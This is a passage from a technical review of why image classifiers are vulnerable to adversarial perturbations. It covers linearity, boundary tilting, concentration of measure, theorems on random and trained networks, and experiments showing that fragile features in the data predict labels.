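Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the reply more broadly. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, some with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, some on one-step perturbations and some on PGD perturbations. The gradient penalty protected about as well as PGD training for the same loss of clean accuracy, even though it ignores curvature and so should offer little protection against a many-step attack that depends on curvature. Across these networks, vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, and for a given gradient size the training method made little difference.

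The budget in that experiment was 0.5% of the pixel range, or just over one brightness level, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget is eight levels. So the results are consistent if the loss is close to linear for invisible changes and curvature matters more as the budget grows.

### Many dimensions are not enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016) make a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the effect of the perturbation grows with n, but point out that the picture's own contribution to the output, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, can grow just as fast. In that case the ratio between the two stays the same, and extra pixels do not make the model more fragile.

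They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained one model on the usual digits of 28 by 28 pixels and another on digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting the models to misclassify 99% of the digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these norms by the square root of the number of pixels gives 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel. Although the large digits had 51 times as many pixels, the perturbation they needed was just as visible.

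This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result, where enlarging the pictures did make the networks more vulnerable. The results probably differ because of how well the pictures line up with the weights. Suppose every input value is +1 or −1 and every weight has size 0.01, with n = 150,528 as before. If every input value has the same sign as its weight, the picture contributes 1,505 to the output, and a perturbation that adds or subtracts 5.9 makes no practical difference. If the signs are unrelated, the picture typically contributes only 3.9, and the same perturbation can reverse the answer.

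The support vector machine was close to the first case. Its weights, viewed as a picture, looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, so real digits aligned well with them. Random networks are the second case, and the CIFAR-10 networks were apparently somewhere in between. This would also explain why strong enough PGD training removed the effect of size. The number of inputs determines how much a well-aligned perturbation can change the output, but whether that is enough to change the answer depends on how strongly ordinary pictures affect the output.

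Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task on which a linear model has no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained model had weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving a picture to the decision boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further turned it into a picture of the other class, so a person would agree with the model at each stage. This model is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension aren't enough on their own to produce adversarial examples.

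They also doubt that the logistic regression result is a good guide to why deep networks fail. The perturbation that pushed the error rate on 3s and 7s to 99% is easy to see, and they read it as a rough picture of the difference between the two digits. The perturbations that fool deep networks on ImageNet, however, are invisible and look like noise.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A decision boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary with almost no ordinary inputs falling on the wrong side. But the boundary may then pass very close to the data.

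Tanay and Griffin's simplest case has two dimensions. The first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of one millionth, so the second coordinate's typical size is 0.001 and the data form a thin horizontal streak. The boundary is a straight line through the centre. At a tilt of 0° the line is vertical, so the answer depends only on the first coordinate. Tanay and Griffin compare a boundary tilted by 9° with one tilted by 81°. The last row of the table uses their formula for a more extreme tilt, and the middle column gives the distance for an input at (1, 0), which is typical of its class.

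| Tilt of the boundary | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Inputs that get a different answer than at 9° |
|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0.99 | none |
| 81° | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 1.8% |

Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° makes the smallest successful perturbation about six times smaller, but would barely change the results of a test on ordinary data. If the second coordinate didn't vary at all in that data, no tilt below 90° would change any of the answers.

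To reach the 81° boundary from (1, 0), the input moves by 0.02 in the first coordinate, which separates the classes, and by 0.15 in the second, about 150 times as far as the data normally vary in that direction. The first coordinate still places the changed input clearly in its class, but the input no longer resembles anything in the data.

Random noise would also cross the tilted boundary quite often in two dimensions, but rarely in thousands of dimensions. This fits the finding that networks withstand random noise much better than chosen perturbations.

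When the boundary is tilted, the effect of a perturbation is still the sum of each change times its weight. The 81° boundary corresponds to a score of x₁ + 6.3x₂, so the larger weight is on the coordinate that hardly varies. On ordinary data that coordinate contributes about 0.006 to the score, but a deliberate change of 0.15 contributes nearly 1. Tilting explains how a model can have large weights that barely affect its scores on ordinary data.

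Tanay and Griffin then showed that tilting occurs in trained linear models. They trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. For each model, they measured the angle between the weights and the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle was about 4° with the strongest regularisation and about 83° with the weakest. The error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate level. As regularisation weakened further, the models fitted the training digits better and new ones worse, and their weights turned increasingly towards directions in which the digits vary little. The perturbations that fooled these models were smaller and looked more like noise.

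A model can do well in ordinary testing and still have this problem, so overfitting alone doesn't explain it. The researchers also trained models on digits that they had first rescaled so that every direction varied equally, a common step called whitening, and chose the regularisation that gave the best test performance. The error rate was 1.5%, better than the 2.7% of the earlier models, yet a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter the answer. Rescaling had magnified directions that contained little more than rounding errors, and the model had put most of its weight on them. This model was also fragile to random changes, so it isn't a close match for a typical deep network. But it shows that a good result on ordinary data places almost no limit on how far a boundary can tilt.

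It is less certain that deep networks fail for the same reason. Tanay and Griffin proposed this as a hypothesis because the perturbations look similar. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on the hypothesis and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. But Salvatore and colleagues cite evidence that some adversarial examples stay within the range of natural variation, and a tilt away from the data cannot explain those.

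### Why would training produce such weights?

Linearity explains how tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output for a given set of weights, but not why training produces weights that respond strongly to patterns a person can't see. A partial answer is that training never corrects some of the random weights it starts with.

Suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training picture. A first-layer unit multiplies this value by a weight, and the product is always 0. The weight has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is 0 and training leaves it at its random starting value. Brightening the pixel later changes the output by an amount that depends on this weight. The same happens with any combination of pixels that never varies in the training data.

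Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove this for two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns and the data lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the input. If the data leave a fixed share of the input directions unused and a fixed share of the units is active, the size of the gradient in the unused directions stays above a constant, however many dimensions the input has. Under stronger conditions, a small perturbation in those directions changes the answer, and the same perturbation works for many inputs. Starting from smaller random weights makes the network more robust, because smaller weights remain in the unused directions after training. An L2 penalty also helps, because it shrinks those weights during training.

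Real pictures fit the assumption only roughly. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance, but the data still vary slightly in the others. The theorem about changed answers also requires far more unused directions than units. Even if CIFAR-10 had no variance outside those 216 directions, this condition would allow only about eight units in the first layer. The bound on the gradient doesn't have this restriction, so it is more relevant to networks of realistic size.

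The leftover weights also differ from the tilt that Tanay and Griffin observed. Their support vector machines never tilted along completely flat directions, because there is nothing to overfit where the data do not vary. A network trained by gradient descent can have both problems, with random weights where the data are flat and overfitted weights where they vary a little.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as their convolutional networks trained, the input gradients became smaller on the training pictures but larger on the test pictures, and the gap grew with the square root of the number of input values. They suggest that, on pictures outside the training set, a network's gradients tend to return to what they were before training, when the weights were random. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum raised test accuracy slightly but made the networks considerably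 more vulnerable.

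## Is the fragility forced by high dimension, or made by the network and its training?

Better training might remove leftover random weights and overfitting. Some researchers have argued that part of the problem would remain however a network was trained, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost every point lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where a region's "measure" is the share of the space, or of the probability, that it contains.

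### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

Suppose the data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. On average, the errors are farthest from the other points if they form a single round cap around one pole. In three dimensions, this cap reaches only 11.5° from the pole, and a point on the equator is 1.27 from its edge.

In 500 dimensions the cap extends almost to the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. Over the whole sphere, the first coordinate follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, and 1% of points lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above zero. The cap therefore begins at a height of 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10. A typical point lies near the equator, so it is within about 0.10 of an error, while two random points are about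 1.41 apart.

| Share of the sphere in error | Distance in 3 dimensions | In 500 | In 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.27 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.01% | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.010 |
| one in a million | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.012 |

Making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance in 500 dimensions.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*. The two classes were spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving the changed point back onto its sphere after each step so that it stayed in its class. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was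 on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the same sphere as the data, so boundary tilting can't explain them.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, p is the accuracy, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere and that the model makes some errors, but nothing else about the model. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit. The first network was also not far from the limit, which is only 0.23 even at one error in ten million.

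The theorem doesn't imply that errors must exist. A rule that compares the input's length with 1.15 makes none, and every data point is 0.15 from its boundary. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that can express such a rule because its units square their inputs. The network's decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect solution. With a million training points, more than 300 coefficients fell outside that range. The estimated error rate was still far below one in a billion, because on a typical point the coefficients that are too high cancel out those that are too low.

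They also started this network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. In this experiment, training caused the errors, which were close to ordinary points because the dimension was high.

### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies even to a classifier without errors. They treat pictures as points in a cube with n sides running from 0 to 1, and make two assumptions about a class. The classifier assigns it at most half of the cube, and its probability density never exceeds some number U. If the class covered the whole cube evenly, U would be 1. A random picture from the class then either has a wrong label already or lies within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label,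 with a probability of at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*.

If each of 1,000 classes evenly covers its own thousandth of the cube, U is 1,000, and for ε = 2 the formula gives 99.97%. In an ImageNet-sized picture, an L2 distance of 2 is about 1.3 brightness levels per value, which nobody would notice. The guarantee is much weaker for the max norm. At a common budget such as 8/255, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

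*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that pictures come from a generative model, a function that turns a code (a list of random numbers) into a picture. The codes follow a Gaussian distribution, and the function is smooth, so a small change to the code makes only a limited change to the picture. A code of 1,000 numbers typically has a length of about 32. But because of concentration, if a class contains at most half of the probability, all but 2.3% of codes are within a distance of 2 of a code outside that class. Since the function is smooth, nearby codes give similar pictures, which puts an upper limit on the robustness of every classifier. The limit is tighter when the function is smoother, and it applies to natural pictures only as far as such a model can produce them.

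Both theorems apply to every classifier, including a person who sorts pictures by looking at them. If either theorem guaranteed invisible perturbations that change the label of ordinary photographs, an invisible change to most photographs of cats would be enough to make that person stop calling them cats. This doesn't happen, so the theorem's assumptions must fail for natural pictures at such small distances. In the cube theorem, the doubtful assumption is that U is small, because photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and a point chosen at random from it looks like static.

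### How natural pictures differ

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly packed image classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around the pictures, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and calculated its volume. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box was about 0.45 times the side of the cube at 32 by 32 pixels and about 0.05 times at 96 by 96. The cube theorem guarantees nothing at the distortions typical of their attacks unless the average side is more than 0.999 times the side of the cube.

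The researchers made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals, so that they had enough for the calculation. This probably makes the classes look more compact than they are, but the shortfall is so large that the effect hardly matters. Compactness doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because two compact classes can still lie close together. We have no practical way to measure how far apart classes of natural images are.

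Shafahi and colleagues also argued that dimension alone isn't the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels. Doubling the side of a picture doubles its L2 length, and they proved that it also doubles the length of the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on the larger digits, as they had when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures the same way. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem. The one for 112 by 112 pixels withstood perturbations about twice as long as the one for 56 by 56 did. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

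Vulnerability also depends on the data. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, almost as many as the 3,136 in a 56 by 56 picture of a digit, yet networks for CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute part of this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers U.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took large pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on these pictures, using four architectures, with and without defences. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated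 pictures.

The total L2 length of the perturbation still grew, because the larger pictures have 39 times as many values. It grew by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the AI-generated pictures, while the pictures' own length grew about sixfold. Both factors lie between those for two theoretical cases. If size made no difference, as in the MNIST theorem, the perturbations would also have grown about sixfold. If the classes were spread evenly over the cube, the perturbations guaranteed by the theorem would not have grown at all.

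Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or geometry together with the data. One of their architectures, built on the image model CLIP, rescales every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so it always had the same number of inputs. The distortion needed to fool its undefended version on the seeds still fell tenfold, so the number of inputs to the network can't be the whole explanation.

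Real decision boundaries are also more complicated than a flat surface. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that random noise has an exponentially small chance of crossing a nearby flat boundary in high dimensions. For a picture the size of CIFAR-10's, if the noise can be up to ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, the chance that at least one of 2,000 random tries crosses a flat boundary is about one in 30,000. When the researchers tested networks that told two CIFAR-10 classes apart, noise under the same conditions fooled them on about 41% of the vulnerable test pictures. The boundary must therefore curve around the pictures or come close to them in many directions.

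### How much more robust could a classifier be?

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their limit explains the errors of a network trained on MNIST. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth as far, so its errors were much closer than its error rate requires.

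*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026) compares networks with the most robust classifier possible for the same data. Its simplest model has d training points in d dimensions. Each point is its own class, and each coordinate is drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each point then has a length of about √d, and any two are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that chooses the nearest training point withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance between two points, or about 71 for d = 10,000.

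The network in this model is linear, and for each training point it outputs exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation of a few units changes its answer, however large d is. Its robustness is therefore only about 1/√d of the best possible.

The proof relies on the network using very little of the input. With d = 10,000, the output for one class has to be 0 on the other 9,999 training points, so the weights for that class must be at right angles to all of them, which leaves a single direction. The class's own point has a length of 100, but its component in that direction is one draw from the bell curve, typically about 1 or less. The output depends only on this component, so a short perturbation can cancel it. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. The nearest-point classifier uses all 10,000 directions, and changing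 its answer takes a much longer perturbation.

The fragility comes mostly from requiring outputs of exactly zero for the wrong classes. Another linear network could use each training point, divided by d, as the weights for its class. For d = 10,000, it would output about 1 for the correct class and typically within 0.02 of zero for the others, and it would be almost as robust as the nearest-point classifier. A linear network for these data can therefore be robust, but it becomes fragile if training forces its outputs to match their targets exactly.

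Gao and colleagues prove a similar gap for two classes with 2ᵈ points between them, again for linear networks with exact outputs. For non-linear networks they give a more general argument. Take a picture and the nearest picture of another class, a distance L away. Along the straight line between them, the difference between the two classes' scores changes by

L × the average of (gradient length × cos θ),

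where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attack moves along the gradient, where the cosine is 1. If the gradient has roughly the same length everywhere, the attack can produce the same change in the score over a distance of only L × |cos θ|. If the cosine is 0.1, the perturbation is a tenth as long as the line.

In experiments with 12-dimensional artificial data, the theory predicted that trained linear networks would be on average 0.33 times as robust as the best classifier, and the measured figure was 0.36. ReLU networks were about 0.33 times as robust. Because 12 is a small dimension, these results give little evidence about the 1/√d trend in large images.

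The evidence from photographs is weaker. Gao and colleagues perturbed four ImageNet pictures of English springer spaniels until the network Inception-ResNet-v2 classified them as Afghan hounds. The perturbations had an L2 length of about 5.8, while the nearest pictures of Afghan hounds were 161 to 198 away. The perturbations were between 6% and 8% of half that distance, and the theory predicted between 3% and 8%. For one picture the prediction was too low by a factor of 2.4. The comparison also overstates the robustness of the ideal classifier, because much of the distance between two photographs comes from the background and the pose, and a much smaller change might turn one dog into the other. The title of a short version of the work, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), is more cautious and suits this evidence better.

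The best classifier also depends on the data. Giving an input the label of its nearest training point works well for Gao and colleagues' random points but fails on the two spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that a point on the outer sphere is generally closer to points on the inner sphere (about 1.64 away) than to others on its own (about 1.84). It constructs a robust classifier for the spheres by linking points within a certain distance of each other, so that the inner points form one large, fully linked group and the outer points remain isolated. Gilmer and colleagues had found it extremely hard to train standard networks to be robust on the same task in high dimensions.

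### Networks with random weights

Other theorems show that networks can be fragile before any training. In 2020 Daniely and Shacham proved this for fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers, and layers that get narrower. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a perturbation of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change such a network's answer on an input x with d values. Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues later relaxed the conditions on width.

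Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the result to convolutional networks. They assume that:

- the weights are independent Gaussian draws at the usual starting scale;
- the number of layers is fixed, and the layers don't widen too much from one to the next;
- the units have a smooth response curve, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it;
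- the network chooses between two classes.

For a given input, a single gradient step of constant length then changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input's d values are not close to zero, the step is about 1/√d times as long as the input.

As in Bubeck and colleagues' proof, the output changes sign because the gradient stays nearly constant over the short distance needed. This is harder to show for convolutional layers, so Daniely and Mehalel first had to prove a bound on how much a random convolution can stretch its input.

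*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that much shorter perturbations would not work on such networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. For an input with n values, a successful perturbation must be at least on the order of 1/√n times the size of the input. Together, the two results imply that the smallest successful perturbation of a random network is roughly this size.

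Neither result requires bad data or overfitting. But a random network's answers have no meaning, so a changed answer is not an error by any outside standard. Training also might not preserve the fragility, so *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies trained networks directly.

### Training that selects a fragile solution

Vardi and colleagues consider two-layer ReLU networks and training points from two classes, where every point has length √d and the points are nearly at right angles to one another. They first show that a robust network exists for these data. It has one unit for each training point, with weights in the direction of that point and an offset that keeps the unit switched off for the others. Changing the network's answer on any training point takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d.

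They then prove that training finds a fragile network instead. The proof assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the logistic or exponential loss. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the loss can keep falling towards zero only if the weights grow. Earlier work had shown that the proportions between the weights then approach those of a network that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for minimising the sum of squared weights while giving every training point an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network satisfying those conditions is fragile.

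An example shows why small weights and robustness conflict. The training set has 2,500 points in 10,000 dimensions, half in each of two classes. Each point is a vector of length 100, exactly at right angles to all the others.

One solution uses only two units. The weights of the first point along the sum of all the positive examples, and those of the second along the sum of all the negative ones. Half the sum of the squared weights is then about 0.7. Another solution uses a separate unit for every point, which raises that figure to at least 25, and higher with the offsets that make the network robust. The robust network withstands perturbations of length up to about 25, while a perturbation of length 2 is enough to bring the two-unit network's output to zero on every training point. This perturbation subtracts a little of every positive example and adds a little of every negative one, or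 the reverse, and the 2,500 small effects add up.

The theorem generalises the example. With m training points and balanced classes, there is one perturbation, with a length on the order of √(d/m), that changes the answer on every training point when it is added to the points in one class and subtracted from those in the other. This holds for any number of units and any starting weights, if training reaches zero loss. For about √d random points, the perturbation is around d^(1/4) long, which is still much shorter than √d.

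The proof's main restriction is that there must be far fewer training points than dimensions, and fewer still if the points are correlated. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, and they are far from at right angles to each other. Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to larger datasets in which only a few points have the minimum output of 1. In their experiments, the same kind of perturbation changed nearly all the answers even when training points far outnumbered dimensions, and the network's width made no difference. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks.

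In 2023 Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the argument to clustered data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. In this setting the trained network also does well on new points from the clusters, so a test on ordinary data wouldn't reveal its fragility. Gao and colleagues point out that the argument still requires the cluster centres to be nearly at right angles to one another.

### Which claims conflict?

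The theorems about every classifier conflict with the claim that networks are needlessly fragile if both apply to the same data and perturbation size. Classes can't be so spread out that every classifier is fragile if they are also separated well enough for a robust classifier to exist. For photographs and invisible perturbations, the evidence suggests that a robust classifier exists, since people's answers don't change and the classes are far too compact for the cube theorem to apply. For larger perturbations, the limit on robustness is unknown, but Shafahi and colleagues' comparison suggests it may well be lower for varied photographs than for digits.

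Gilmer and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the results about training because it only describes what follows once a classifier makes errors. On the spheres, they conclude that the only way to become more robust is to make fewer errors. That conclusion doesn't apply to natural images. They acknowledge that adversarial training has made networks more robust without reducing their test error, and their MNIST comparison shows how much room there is for such improvement.

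In the example with 2,500 points, the two-unit network depends on a few combined directions, and a point of length 100 has a component of only 2 along the direction of the attack. This is feature compression in Gao and colleagues' sense, and Vardi and colleagues' theorem on the bias of gradient descent gives a reason why training would produce it. Gao and colleagues contrast their account with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' because they attribute fragility more to the gradient's angle than to its size. But angle and size are closely linked, because a gradient that points further away from the line between two pictures has to be longer to produce the same change in score between them.

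Researchers disagree more about the role of the data. Gao and colleagues argue that fragility comes from the network's compression rather than from non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict a label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In Vardi and colleagues' theorem, the perturbation is a weighted sum of the training examples, so the data determine its direction, even though the training method makes the network sensitive to it.

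Fragility could come from both the random starting weights and the bias of gradient descent, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If most of the fragility is left over from the starting weights, making those weights smaller should reduce it, as Melamed and colleagues found for data in a flat subspace. In Vardi and colleagues' setting, smaller starting weights would make no difference, because training produces a fragile network from any starting weights that lead to zero loss.

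## Is the perturbation a meaningless quirk or a real signal in the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint pattern that makes a network call a cat a dog often has something to do with real dogs. It would not if the only causes were faults of a particular network, namely leftover random weights and overfitted boundaries. The paper claims that photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label well, and that training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. A small perturbation can reverse such a pattern while leaving the ears, tail and fur unchanged.

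### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A measure of how furry a picture looks would be a feature. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they give three definitions:

- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, where ρ is positive.
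- A feature is γ-robustly useful if the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each input.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more.

Suppose a feature f averages 0.6 on pictures of cats (labeled y = +1) and −0.6 on pictures of dogs (y = −1), so y·f(x) averages 0.6. If an attacker can shift f by at most 0.2 on any picture, the worst-case average is 0.4 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift f by 1, the average drops to −0.4, and the feature points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature, because both lower the loss on unmodified pictures.

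A linear feature is a weighted sum of the pixels. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the possible shift in such a feature is ε times the dual norm of the weights, divided by the standard deviation of the sum over the data. A linear feature is therefore fragile if its weights are large but the sum hardly varies between pictures. Goh found that none of the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs was both useful and fragile, but a sum of many fragile, weakly useful directions was both.

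Goh also found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that meets the definition, even though only its robust part predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore needed an experiment to show that the fragile patterns themselves predict the label.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The experiment on CIFAR-10 has four steps:

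1. Train an ordinary network, in this case a ResNet-50, a common design with 50 layers.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class t and use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the network answer t. The budget is an L2 norm of 0.5, or a little over two brightness levels per value.
3. Replace the picture's label with t.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

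The perturbations are almost invisible, so the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Ilyas and colleagues made one version with random target classes and another in which the true class determined the target, so that every dog was labelled "frog", every cat "deer", and so on through the ten classes. They repeated both on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broader ones.

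| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, targets fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes. However, neither relabelled training set would have trained a network to favour that answer.

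The version with fixed targets is the harder test because a network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs "frog" and get almost everything wrong. The new network's 43.7% accuracy can only come from the perturbations, and the patterns in them must also occur in unmodified pictures of the target class. The result also rules out Goh's mixed features as the explanation. The perturbation would reverse the useless part of a mixed feature and leave the robust part tied to the wrong label, so the new network would do badly on ordinary pictures.

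To check which of the two signals the new network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also tested it against the shifted labels, where the right answer for a dog is "frog". It scored 16.2% on the shifted labels and 43.7% on the true ones. When they repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, the new network scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Those perturbations contained little that helped with ordinary pictures, so the new network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

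### Removing the fragile patterns from the data

A companion experiment uses a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each picture x, a program takes an unrelated picture from the training set and changes its pixels until its activations match those of x in the last layer before the logits of an adversarially trained network. The altered picture gets x's label. It contains whatever the network responds to in x. Any other patterns come from a picture chosen without regard to that label, so they shouldn't help predict it.

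Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way, without perturbations, and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

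The control was a training set made by matching the activations of an ordinary network. A network trained on it was 87.7% accurate on clean pictures but only 0.8% accurate on adversarial pictures at the smaller budget. The training method was the same both times, so the data must account for much of the difference. This is evidence against any explanation in which ordinary training makes a network equally fragile whatever the data.

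The robustness is modest, though, and it nearly disappears under larger perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports robust accuracies of 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack at a max-norm budget of 4/255. At 8/255, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. These figures don't contradict the original ones, because a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, more than three times the largest budget in the table.

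To see what the new network had learned, Crawford and colleagues repeated the matching procedure with it in place of the adversarially trained one. The resulting pictures mostly looked like the unrelated starting pictures, as they do for an ordinary network. Filtering the data through a robust network removes some non-robust features, but it seems that others remained in the robustified pictures and that the new network learned them through ordinary training.

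### Two overlapping clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for exact mathematics. The two classes are Gaussian clouds, with the same shape and with centres on opposite sides of zero. If the coordinates vary independently, and coordinate i has a class average of ±μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ², the most accurate classifier gives the answer

sign(μ₁x₁/σ₁² + μ₂x₂/σ₂² + … + μₙxₙ/σₙ²).

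A coordinate with a small variance gets a large weight, because even a small difference between the classes stands out there.

In a simple example, each input has two coordinates. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time, one that uses only the second 98%, and one that uses both almost 99%. The classifier that uses both gives them weights of 1 and 40, so a typical input, (1, 0.1), has a score of 5. A perturbation of length 0.125 can bring that score to zero, although the centres of the two classes are about 2 apart.

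In Tanay and Griffin's example of a tilted boundary, the low-variance direction carried no information about the class, but here it is the best evidence available. Training on more data would keep its weight large, and ignoring it would make the classifier less accurate.

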